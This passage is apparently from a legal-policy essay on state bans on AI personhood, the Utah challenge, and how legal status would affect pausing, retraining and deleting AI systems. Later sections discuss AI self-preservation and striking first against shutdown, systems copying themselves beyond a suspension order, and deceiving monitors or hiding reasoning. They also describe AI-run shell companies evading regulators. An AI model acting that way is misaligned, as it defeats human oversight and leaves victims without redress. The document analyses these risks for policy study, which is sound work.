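| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | Nobody may grant AI personhood; existing kinds of legal entity keep theirs | Kalantry |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | The legal definition of "person" excludes AI | The Regulatory Review |
| Utah | In force since 1 May 2024 | No governmental entity may grant or recognise AI personhood | KSL |
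| Tennessee | In force since 23 April 2026 | "Person", "human being", "life" and "natural person" exclude AI | Orrick |
| Oklahoma | House passed it 94–2 in March 2026; not known to have become law | AI cannot be a person | The Regulatory Review |
| Ohio | Introduced in September 2025; no floor vote known; lapses at the end of 2026 | AI is nonsentient, and cannot be a person, own property, manage a company or bear liability | Strohacker |
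| Missouri | Two bills; neither known to have become law | One copies Utah's list; the other declares AI non-sentient | The Regulatory Review |
| South Carolina | Not known to have become law | Copies Utah's list | The Regulatory Review |
| Washington | Not known to have become law | Copies Utah's list | The Regulatory Review |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | James |
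| US Congress | No personhood ban known | None | None |

All four bans in force are ordinary statutes, which the next legislature can repeal by an ordinary vote. Many states that had relied on a statute against same-sex marriage added a constitutional amendment after *Goodridge*, because they had seen that a state court could legalise such marriages. If a court in Hawaii, say, recognised an AI system as a legal person, legislators elsewhere might likewise ask their voters to approve constitutional amendments against AI personhood. Advocates of repeal would then have to persuade voters as well as legislators.

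### How the wording differs

Suppose a woman asks a state court to stop a company from deleting an AI model, and says she is suing on the model's behalf. How a legislative ban would affect her case would depend on its wording.

Tennessee and North Dakota ban AI personhood by defining "person" to exclude AI, so when a statute gives a right to a "person", judges can't read that word to include an AI system. Because the definition tells judges how to read statutes, a plaintiff's lawyer could argue that it doesn't change the common law, though a judge might well take it as a sign of what the legislature wants.

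The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 249* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". These entities include courts, city councils, and agencies that make rules or decide disputes. The ban also covers the legislature, but it has little force there because the legislature could amend the statute.

Utah's law is less clear about what a judge can't grant. It defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person. If having a single right makes something a person, the court can't give the model any rights. But if personhood means having the full set of rights and obligations, a judge might order the company to keep a copy of the model without granting it personhood.

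Ohio's bill would also remove the factual argument by stating that nobody may consider an AI system to have consciousness, self-awareness or similar traits. The judge would have to treat even the strongest scientific evidence the woman could bring as irrelevant. Legislators can decide what legally follows if a model is conscious, but not whether it is conscious. The bill covers every future system as well as today's.

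The sponsor of Ohio's bill wants its liability rules to stop companies escaping responsibility for harm done by AI systems. Users and owners would be responsible for that harm, whether or not they used the system as intended. A developer would be liable for defects in design, construction or instructions. A parent company would be liable only if the victim proved that someone had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying, that the corporate structure had served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent had directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself. But these rules place much of the burden on users, who may know least about the system. Because the bill makes parent companies liable "only" in these cases, it could even protect one that a victim might otherwise have held liable on other grounds.

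A bare statement that AI is not a person can help a defendant too. OpenAI, facing a claim that ChatGPT practised law without a licence, has replied that ChatGPT is not a person. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) reports that Kentucky's proposal aims to address this problem in criminal law by keeping people responsible when they use AI to carry out a crime. California has a comparable civil rule, described by Kalantry, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The California rule protects victims without settling whether an AI system could ever be a legal person.

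### The lawsuit against Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project and a local lawyer, Joel Ban, sued Utah in January 2025. Their *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* asks a state court in Salt Lake City to declare Utah's whole personhood ban invalid under the state constitution. The suit is mainly about animals, but if it succeeded in full, it would also lift the ban on AI personhood.

Two of the four claims concern the separation of powers. The Project argues that courts have always been able to recognise new holders of rights under the common law, and that the ban is a "legislative attempt to mandate legal conclusions". It concedes that the legislature may create and modernise law. Since legislatures often override the common law, the Project has to explain why this statute is different. Its best answer is that the ban stops judges from considering a whole class of claims, whatever the facts, rather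 than replacing one rule with another.

A third claim relies on a clause against granting irrevocable privileges. Utah's courts have linked that clause to the principle that no legislature can pass a law its successors can't repeal. The claim looks weak because Utah's legislature can repeal the ban at any time.

The fourth claim relies on the clause guaranteeing access to the courts. Utah lets people leave money in trust for a pet. The Project argues, as it did in New York, that this makes the pet a legal person, and that the ban has therefore abolished any lawsuit to enforce such a trust without offering a substitute. This is the most concrete of the four claims, but it would do the least for AI systems, which have no existing remedy to lose. A judge who agreed could restore the pet trusts and leave the rest of the ban in place.

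The Office of the Utah Attorney General responded in March 2025 with *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof*, which argued first that the Project lacks standing. The Project claims no injury of its own and relies on a Utah doctrine that lets a suitable plaintiff raise a question of great public importance. In *Gregory v. Shurtleff*, the Utah Supreme Court applied the doctrine to let a group of officials and citizens bring two of their four challenges to an education law. The state replied that people with pet trusts would be better plaintiffs, and that there is "no public clamor for endowing animals with human rights". It also cited a new statute that would abolish this kind of standing when it took effect that May.

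The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* answers that the new statute is not retroactive and covers only private claims for compensation or similar relief, not challenges to a law. It adds that a plaintiff has to be appropriate, not the best available. To show public importance, it quotes Brooks himself telling senators that nonhuman personhood was "really quite a big issue". These are good answers for a case filed in January 2025, but a group challenging the ban on behalf of AI systems today would have a harder time, because the state would argue that the group now has to show an injury of its own.

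The state's second argument was that the case raises a political question, one that the constitution leaves to the elected branches. It said that no court has workable standards for deciding which animals deserve rights. The Project replied that it is only asking the court to decide whether the legislature exceeded its powers, which is ordinary work for judges. That seems right, but it limits what the Project can win. If it succeeds, judges in Utah will regain the power to consider claims for animals and AI systems, but they could still reject every one.

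The state also argued that the ban "merely codifies a long-standing principle". If so, it changes little, and a narrow reading might leave room for limited protections short of personhood. The Project argues for the broadest possible reading, because that makes the ban look more extreme. This is risky for an advocate, because if the court accepted the broad reading and then upheld the law, nonhuman claimants in Utah would be worse off than if nobody had sued.

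In *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, Davis expected the court either to hear oral argument or to rule on the written filings alone. Rost said the case was still pending in June 2026, and no ruling is known as of early December.

The Project lacks a plaintiff like Edith Windsor, who owed tax because of the Defense of Marriage Act. Utah's ban has not yet caused anyone harm that is easy to prove, and an AI system that loses the chance to become a legal person can't sue over it. A stronger challenge might come from an ordinary dispute about money, such as one in which a relative cites the ban to contest a pet trust.

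### Should a ban expire?

The strongest argument for banning AI legal personhood concerns liability. The sponsor of Oklahoma's ban wants to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". Kalantry, a law professor who criticises the bans' reasoning, agrees that AI systems should not be legal persons now, mainly because personhood could shield developers from victims' claims. A ban also makes the law clear to businesses before anyone builds a company on the assumption that an AI system can be a legal person. It is also arguably more democratic for elected legislators, rather than a judge hearing a single dispute, to decide whether to create a new class of legal persons.

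Some sponsors rely instead on a claim about human nature. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor answered "imago dei", the belief that God made humans in his image. Brooks told his colleagues that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Kalantry found from the record and her own enquiries that legislators in Idaho and Utah treat human genetics as the test of personhood. That test can't explain why both states let companies be legal persons. A defender could reply that companies are tools for human beings, but this is an argument from usefulness, and a legislature might one day find it useful to make some AI systems legal persons too.

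Rost objects that the laws have no built-in means of correction. None of them expires, provides for scientific review or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. He would accept a ban now if it expired after, for example, ten years unless legislators renewed it. Alternatively, legislators would have to reconsider the ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the evidence had materially changed.

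He overstates the problem when he says that the laws close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal them. Advocates for AI systems must now persuade legislators to reopen a settled matter, but an expiry date would require supporters of the ban to defend it again. Letting the ban lapse would not make any AI system a legal person, since the courts would go back to deciding the question under ordinary law.

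Expiry has a drawback that Rost does not consider. In ten years, AI companies will have much more money for lobbying than advocates for AI welfare, and some of those companies may want to shift their liability onto an artificial person. If the ban and the rules on human responsibility expired together, those companies would only have to block a renewal. Legislators could avoid this by making the rules permanent and letting only the ban expire.

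A review clause is safer, but someone has to start the review. Rost offers Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 as a model. The Act has both a committee and a list of the animals it covers, though Rost describes a committee that advises Parliament in place of a list. The list includes vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives, and a minister can add other invertebrates. The Act is arguably a better model for AI than the version Rost describes, because it gives a clear answer today and a procedure for changing it.

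Rost's other comparison is weaker. In 1996 Congress barred a federal health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control, and research on gun violence shrank although Congress had not banned it. He fears that research on AI consciousness could shrink in the same way. He admits that the mechanism differs, but the difference is large. The gun researchers depended on money from the agency that Congress had threatened, whereas AI companies pay for much of the research on their own models, and a definition in Tennessee's code gives them no reason to stop.

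A campaign may achieve more by asking for these amendments while a bill is pending than by suing after it passes. Advocates who support strict human liability and ask only for a review clause would be hard to portray as allies of companies that want to avoid paying. They would also be seeking changes to the part of the bill that its sponsors care about least.

### What a ban can and cannot block

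A ban like Utah's can stop the state's own courts from developing the common law in favour of AI systems and stop its cities from granting them rights by local vote. It could also keep AI systems from being parties to many federal cases there.

A state ban on AI personhood can't override the US Constitution. If the Supreme Court held that an AI system was a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment, these bans would fall, as state bans on same-sex marriage did in 2015. Nothing suggests the Court is close to such a ruling. The free speech claims of AI companies and their users are a much more immediate limit on state law, because those companies and users are already legal persons and the bans do not affect their claims.

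It is also unclear whether a ban reaches companies formed elsewhere. A company formed under Delaware's proposal could argue that Utah's ban doesn't apply because its AI is only a manager. Idaho's saving clause gives such a company slightly less secure protection, since it covers kinds of entity that the state recognised before July 2022. Ohio's bill would go further and void the appointment of an AI manager. But American courts normally let the state that formed a company decide who may manage it, and a judge might read the bill as covering only companies formed in Ohio.

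Judgments from other states could cause the sharpest conflict. Suppose a court in a state without a ban orders a developer to pay $50,000 to an AI system, and the developer's only assets are in Utah. The Constitution requires states to honour one another's final judgments, and the Supreme Court has refused to make a general exception for judgments that offend a state's public policy. A Utah judge would have to reconcile that duty with a statute that forbids recognising the system as a person, perhaps by ordering payment to a human trustee. Congress tried to exempt states from this duty for same-sex marriages in the Defense of Marriage Act, but repealed the Act in 2022, before the Supreme Court had decided whether that exemption was valid.

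## What a court victory would mean for control and accountability

The company that develops an AI system can currently pause, retrain or delete it, test it under stress, read its records and keep any money it earns. Governments can order some of these actions. A court ruling that gave the system a legal status would change some of these powers, and how many would depend on which status the campaign had sought.

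| Power | Inventor or author | Contracting party | Liable entity | Holder of a right to continued existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Left alone | Burdened: a pause may break a contract | Left alone | Burdened: needs reasons and a review |
| Retraining | Left alone | Burdened: the new version may not do what the old one promised | Burdened: the old version may be evidence | Burdened, or removed if the change would end the system's identity |
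| Deleting | Left alone | Burdened: someone must settle its debts first | Burdened: victims' claims come first | Removed, except perhaps in an emergency or after a trial |
| Testing | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Burdened if a test could damage the system |
| Inspecting | Left alone | Mostly left alone | Left alone, and victims can demand records too | Burdened if a right to privacy follows |
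| Seizing assets | Left alone: it owns nothing | Developer's power removed; courts can seize for creditors | Developer's power removed; courts can seize for victims | Left alone, unless it also owns property |

The two middle columns assume that the system itself is the party or the defendant, and so owns property. If a company fills that role instead and the system only manages the company, the company's debts don't oblige anyone to keep the system running.

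Recognizing an AI system as an inventor would change almost nothing about who controls it or who is accountable for it. If Thaler had won that recognition for DABUS in all 18 jurisdictions, he could still have deleted it. At most, a rival challenging one of the patents might have asked a court to order him to preserve the system as evidence.

A right to continued existence would affect much of developers' routine work. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) expect it to be a fundamental right of any AI system the law recognises as a natural person, as the right to life is for humans. It might include protection from permanent deletion, a right to keep a single persistent identity, and possibly a claim to the energy the system needs. They do not propose this right for today's language models, which they think fail the usual tests of personhood, and they take no position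 on whether anyone should build systems that would pass.

### Off-switches and kill-switches

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, thinks that giving AI systems rights would take away the most basic means of controlling them. He warned in the *Guardian* that "eventually giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", and said that leading models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments. The essay *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes his warning and replies that governments routinely jail people, provided they follow a fair procedure, and could treat AI systems the same way.

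Alexander and Simon develop this reply by distinguishing an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its weights and current state so that it can resume later, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. Suspension limits only the system's liberty, and governments already limit people's liberty through quarantine, pre-trial detention and psychiatric commitment. Human law has not needed to distinguish suspension from destruction because nobody can suspend a person and revive them unharmed.

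They argue that storage is affordable, citing a promise by Anthropic, an AI company, to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But one set of weights per model takes up far less space than the memory and state of every system that might qualify as a separate person.

They also argue that the problem does not arise for an AI system whose only legal status is that of a company, because the state can dissolve the companies it creates. But the software may keep running on a rented server after the company is dissolved, and someone still has to find that server and switch it off.

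### How much process a shutdown would need

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. An agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading his medical reports and letting him reply in writing. He argued that it should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things: Eldridge's interest in the payments; the risk of a wrong decision under the agency's procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it; and the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge lost because he could have a hearing later and would get back pay if he won.

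The constitutional guarantee of due process protects a "person", and only against the government. It would not restrain a developer that switches off its own product for its own reasons, so a campaign would need a statute or a common law rule to do that. A win under one state's common law also would not make an AI system a person under the federal Constitution. The next example therefore assumes that the US Supreme Court has recognised the system as a person and that a government agency orders the shutdown.

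Suppose the system runs a city's water supply. At two in the morning, a monitoring program reports that the system has been collecting passwords for the regional power grid, and the agency wants to shut it down.

For a suspension of a few days, the private interest is small, because the system loses some working time and probably experiences nothing. The public interest is very large, but the risk of error could be large too. Suppose the government monitors a million recognised systems, ten of which are dangerous, and the monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless system in a thousand. It will flag about 1,010 systems, and 99 percent of those suspensions will be mistakes. A court might still allow them, because a harmless system would lose only a few days, while one missed dangerous system could black out a region. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy,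 without a prior hearing, food that its inspectors thought rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. The agency could therefore suspend a system at once, but it would have to offer a prompt hearing afterwards.

A system suspended for ten years would probably lose future opportunities, although Alexander and Simon write that a suspended system surrenders none. Its contracts would lapse, its knowledge would go out of date, and the people who relied on it would find something else. An error rate of 99 percent would be intolerable for a suspension that long. The nearest human precedent is psychiatric commitment, for which the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a higher standard than civil courts normally use. The agency would probably have to meet that standard at a hearing where somebody spoke for the system.

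Alexander and Simon would add regular reviews where the government would have to justify keeping the system off. It might have to show, for example, that no new technique could correct the system without harming its autonomy. They accept that a suspension which never ends is equivalent to deletion.

Deletion makes any mistake permanent, and it adds little to public safety if the alternative is secure storage. A court applying the *Mathews* test would therefore nearly always prefer storage. If the government wanted to delete the system as a punishment, *Mathews* would not be the right test, because the Supreme Court treats criminal procedure differently. Alexander and Simon would then require a trial with a higher burden of proof and hold deletion to the standards of the death penalty, which many countries forbid. The best case for deletion without a trial is an emergency in which engineers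 can stop the system only by destroying the machines it runs on.

Retraining could be harder to justify than a pause, although developers now do it routinely. Alexander and Simon compare compulsory retraining to psychiatric treatment that courts impose on patients, and want judges to examine it with the greatest care. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court let a prison medicate a mentally ill prisoner against his will if he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. New goals for the water system might serve the city's interests, but it is unclear how anyone would show that they served the system's. If retraining changed the system so much that the old one no longer existed, it would amount to deletion. A developer that found a dangerous flaw might have to store the flawed version indefinitely and start the corrected one as a new system.

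### Speed, copies and good lawyers

Because the agency could act before any hearing, the courts need not slow down an emergency suspension. But human officials may be too slow to notice a system that can copy itself in minutes. Alexander and Simon would therefore give the switch to a trusted AI monitor without legal status, and they suggest Scientist AI, a design proposed by Bengio's organisation, LawZero. Recognised systems would also promise to report any dangerous goals they noticed developing in themselves. Self-reporting would help least with the most dangerous systems, because a system that is planning harm has a reason to keep quiet. The monitor would have to be accurate and very hard to deceive, and a legal framework cannot make it so.

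Copies are a more serious problem. A suspension order binds whoever controls the machine, but it does not affect a copy on a server in another country. If that country also recognised the copy as a person, its government might refuse to hand it over. A single off switch would be enough to stop a robot that runs only on its own hardware and cannot be backed up, but not software in data centres.

Storing a system instead of deleting it also creates a risk, because a thief could copy the files or a careless employee could restart them. Alexander and Simon say that a suspended system poses no danger to others while it is off, but a government would have to guard a dangerous model for as long as the system's right lasted.

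A suspended system cannot argue its own case, so it would rely on an agent it had chosen in advance, which could be another AI. A capable system could prepare by choosing an excellent agent, setting money aside and drafting arguments for every likely hearing. Regular reviews would give the agent many chances to win the system's release. If each yearly review had a 3 percent chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one wrongful release in 20 years would be about 46 percent. Alexander and Simon concede that some of this risk would remain. But a good agent would also help courts find the harmless systems among the 1,010, and judges have ways to stop a party from repeatedly filing the same claim.

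The hardest decision comes earlier, when the state chooses which systems to recognise. Alexander and Simon suggest that a system should have to show a strong inclination to act morally and an ability to keep promises. A system that could not be aligned with human values would get no status, and the law would not prevent anyone from switching it off. This requirement makes their scheme look safer, but it works only if the state can tell well-behaved systems from those that imitate good behaviour to gain protection. On their theory, the state recognises natural persons and cannot unmake them, so it could not simply withdraw the status after a mistake.

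In *A Universal Declaration of AI Rights*, Tomlinson and Torrance (2026) asked several language models to propose rights for themselves and merge their proposals. In the merged list, the models accepted human oversight and permitted ending a system after an ethical form of due process. This is weak evidence of how a system would behave when an agency tried to switch it off, because the models learned from a great deal of human writing about rights.

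### Rights that multiply

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* that almost any right for AI systems would start a slide towards human disempowerment. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) argues that rights exist to free their holders from control, so a system with rights is to that extent out of control. He adds that people sympathise with AI systems much more readily than with companies, and that the systems can argue for further rights themselves.

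Hoel gives the example of voting. AI systems can be copied easily, so if they could vote, the copies would soon outnumber human voters. No known lawsuit asks for AI votes, and companies have gained many rights over two centuries but not a vote in national elections. Copying matters more for rights that companies already have. If one piece of software runs 1,000 companies, each company can sue, and in the United States each can also spend money to influence elections.

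Besides Bengio, Alexander and Simon name three other prominent opponents: the historian Yuval Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Suleyman published *A warning about 'model welfare'* in September 2026, and *Thanks to Rights-Balancing* accepts his concern about extending rights to mere objects. Harari and Tegmark discussed the subject at Davos in January 2026. Alexander and Simon cite their discussion under a title that calls granting robots rights and then building superintelligence "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history". The order matters to that warning because a superintelligent system could do much more with a right than a chatbot can. These critics are not all independent of one another, since Tegmark coordinated a declaration against AI personhood that Aguirre's institute led.

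The most immediate of these dangers does not require a court to grant AI systems any legal status. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario from Hoel and Aguirre's paper. Software runs thousands of companies that do business in America and Europe but are registered in the Marshall Islands, which already permits organisations of this kind. When a regulator acts against one company, the group files several court challenges at once, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and forms new ones to hold them. Each is an ordinary company, so a ban on AI personhood would not apply to it.

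If an AI system runs a company with no human managers or staff, nobody in the company can go to prison. Suppose that breaking a rule would earn $10 million and carries a one in five chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so a company that considers only money will break the rule. A human manager facing the same figures might hold back for fear of prison. A fine of more than $50 million would make the offence unprofitable on average, but only if the company had that much to lose. The difference between AI-run and ordinary companies is smaller where human investors set up the AI-run company and collect its profits, because prosecutors can pursue them. It is also limited because executives of ordinary companies seldom go to prison for what their companies do.

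### The case for property and contracts

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also fear that people could lose control of AI, but conclude that AI systems should have some rights. They consider future systems that match human abilities, plan strategically, have at least moderate power and pursue goals that conflict with ours. Under present law, the developer owns such a system and will want to switch it off or reprogram it after discovering the conflict. The system can predict this, so it has a reason to resist or strike first. People can predict that response, which gives them a reason to act even sooner.

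Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off at peace but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose each side gets 3 points if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking a peaceful opponent therefore earns 4 instead of 3, and attacking an aggressive one earns 1 instead of 0.

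Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs. People could then buy a cure for a disease from an AI system and pay it with computing power to use for its own purposes. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it. But many small deals would make peace more valuable to both sides. If trade adds 2 points to each side's payoff from mutual peace, a side that expects the other to keep the peace gets 5 by keeping it too and only 4 by attacking.

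In this simple version, some danger remains even with trade, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. With these numbers, peace is the better choice only if each side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to stay peaceful. If trade adds 7 points, that threshold falls to about 14 percent. The argument depends heavily on how much the two sides can gain from each other.

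Salib and Goldstein reject a right against shutdown on its own, because it would make the AI system better off and people worse off, and because people cannot credibly promise to honour it as systems grow more capable. Alexander and Simon disagree. They think a system will accept an off-switch more readily if the law guarantees that it will be switched back on. They respond that when survival is at stake, only rights the state cannot take away may be enough to produce cooperation, and they leave the details to a companion paper. Salib and Goldstein have the stronger argument on one point, since a legislature can repeal a guarantee, while parties that profit from trading with each other have a reason to keep the peace whatever the law says.

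That reason lasts only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage. If an hour of a system's time earns $1,000 in drug design, the system may gain by paying a person $30 to do its bookkeeping, even if it is the better bookkeeper. But the system could instead start another copy of itself to do the work, and if a copy costs $5 an hour, nobody will earn $30 from it. Salib and Goldstein expect people to stay useful for longer than many others expect, but if they are wrong, the gains from trade shrink and the original dilemma returns.

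Critics can also object that a system could trade peacefully for years, spend its profits on computing power and influence, and turn on its partners once it no longer needed them. Salib and Goldstein consider this and think their proposal would still do more good than harm, though they admit that catastrophic conflict could happen anyway.

The proposal gives some support to Hoel's fear that one right leads to another. A promise of future computing power is worth little to a system that its developer can delete before the promise is kept. Contract rights would therefore create pressure for some protection against deletion, and the first contract dispute would be a natural opportunity to request it.

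### Evidence, punishment and dissolution

Before a court can hold anyone accountable, it has to find out what happened. In American lawsuits the parties must hand over relevant records, a process called discovery, and lawyers in a fraud case will read the managers' emails to learn what they intended. Markovic reports, from Hoel and Aguirre's paper, that the equivalent evidence in an AI-run company would be reasoning logs that could run to billions of documents. At a minute each, one lawyer would need more than 8,000 working years to read a billion of them. Software can search the logs, but some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find hard to read.

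Legal status could make evidence about an AI system harder to get. American companies cannot refuse to hand over documents on the ground that they are incriminating, but people sometimes can. An AI system that a court recognised as a natural person might claim the same protection, and could also keep its discussions with its lawyers secret. If it planned its defence in the same logs that safety inspectors read, a judge would have to decide which passages the inspectors could see. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that AI persons might have a right to privacy, which courts would need to balance against continuous inspection of the systems' workings, but leave that question for later work.

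Developers can also destroy evidence by retraining a model after an accident, but courts can already order them to keep the old version, whatever the model's legal status.

Punishment is a separate problem. Salib and Goldstein point out that a threat deters only those with something to lose. A system that expects its developer to delete it anyway has no reason to fear a fine. If it owned money and wanted to use it, a fine could change its behaviour, as could a limit on its computing power or a ban on certain contracts. This is their second reason for giving AI systems property, and it holds only if the system values what the court takes away. Copying weakens the threat, because a system that cares about a goal may not mind losing one copy if others will keep pursuing it. Where the developer is free to retrain the system, retraining changes its behaviour more directly than a fine.

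When a company dissolves, it must normally pay its creditors before its owners. Courts can often make owners return money they took too early, and can undo transfers meant to cheat creditors. These rules work if someone within the court's reach has the money. If it has gone to a sister company abroad, the victims may have to pursue it from country to country. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that robot rights in general threaten accountability, because such rights could give companies' AI products immunity from the law.

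California's rule against blaming the AI system, in force since January 2026, would limit this danger, because the developer would probably remain liable even if a court later held the system liable too.

### Safeguards that could come with recognition

A legislature that created a new legal status for AI systems could attach conditions to it. A judge can impose some of the same conditions, but mostly only on the system involved in the case.

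| Safeguard | What it would do | Main weakness | Could a court impose it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible human | Gives victims and prosecutors a person to pursue | People may take money to act as a front | Partly: it can appoint a guardian or receiver for one system |
| Registration | Links each AI agent to a human supervisor | The worst operators will not register | No |
| Insurance or capital | Pays victims | Insurers may refuse the largest risks | Partly: it can sometimes demand security from a party |
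| Status limited to one purpose | Keeps a contract ruling from becoming a right to exist | Later lawyers will argue by analogy | Yes |
| Readable records | Let a court see why a system acted | Written reasoning may not reveal the real cause | Partly: it can order a party to keep and disclose records |
| Status the state can withdraw | Allows the correction of mistakes | Gives little security to a system with real interests | Partly: it can limit how long an order lasts |

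Hoel and Aguirre put human control first. According to Markovic, they want every company that operates in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. They would also create a national register with something like a licence plate for each AI agent, ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and increase liability for developers who build opaque agents. International rules against money laundering could cut companies without a responsible human off from the banks. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from selling their names to companies that need a responsible human, or how far one country can restrict companies formed in another. Making the named person pay for serious harm would discourage people from selling their names, because few would accept an unlimited risk for a small fee.

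Brensing doubts that naming a human is enough. He argues that once a system pursues its own goals, its owner's responsibility becomes a formality because the owner no longer makes the decisions. His concern is reasonable, but even formal responsibility gives an owner who will have to pay a reason to keep real control of the system or switch it off.

A limited purpose is the easiest condition for judges to impose, because a ruling binds later courts only on the question it decided. A judge who lets an AI system enforce one contract can state that the decision does not cover deletion. *Debatable AI Persons*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, suggests a broader version for systems whose personhood reasonable people dispute. They would have "patchy" rights, complete in some areas of life and absent in others. The state could pause or modify such a system much more readily than it could confine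 an adult human, but only through an official process. Schwitzgebel prefers this to giving each system a fraction of a person's rights. If the law treated a system as 15 percent of a person and scaled damages to match, someone who cheated it of $1,000 would owe $150 and keep the rest.

A legislature could adopt patchy rights by listing them, but a court would have to build the list over many cases, and the claimants would choose which rights came first.

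Hoel and Aguirre's last safeguard is for developers to use "qualiaphobic" networks, which are designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that people can deny AI systems rights without wronging them. If it worked, this would remove the argument that a system deserves protection for its own sake. But scientists do not agree on what makes anything conscious, so a developer could not prove that its design qualified, and an advocate could still bring the claim. The safeguard also would not answer arguments that legal status would be useful, because a system that feels nothing can still sign a contract, own money or run a company.
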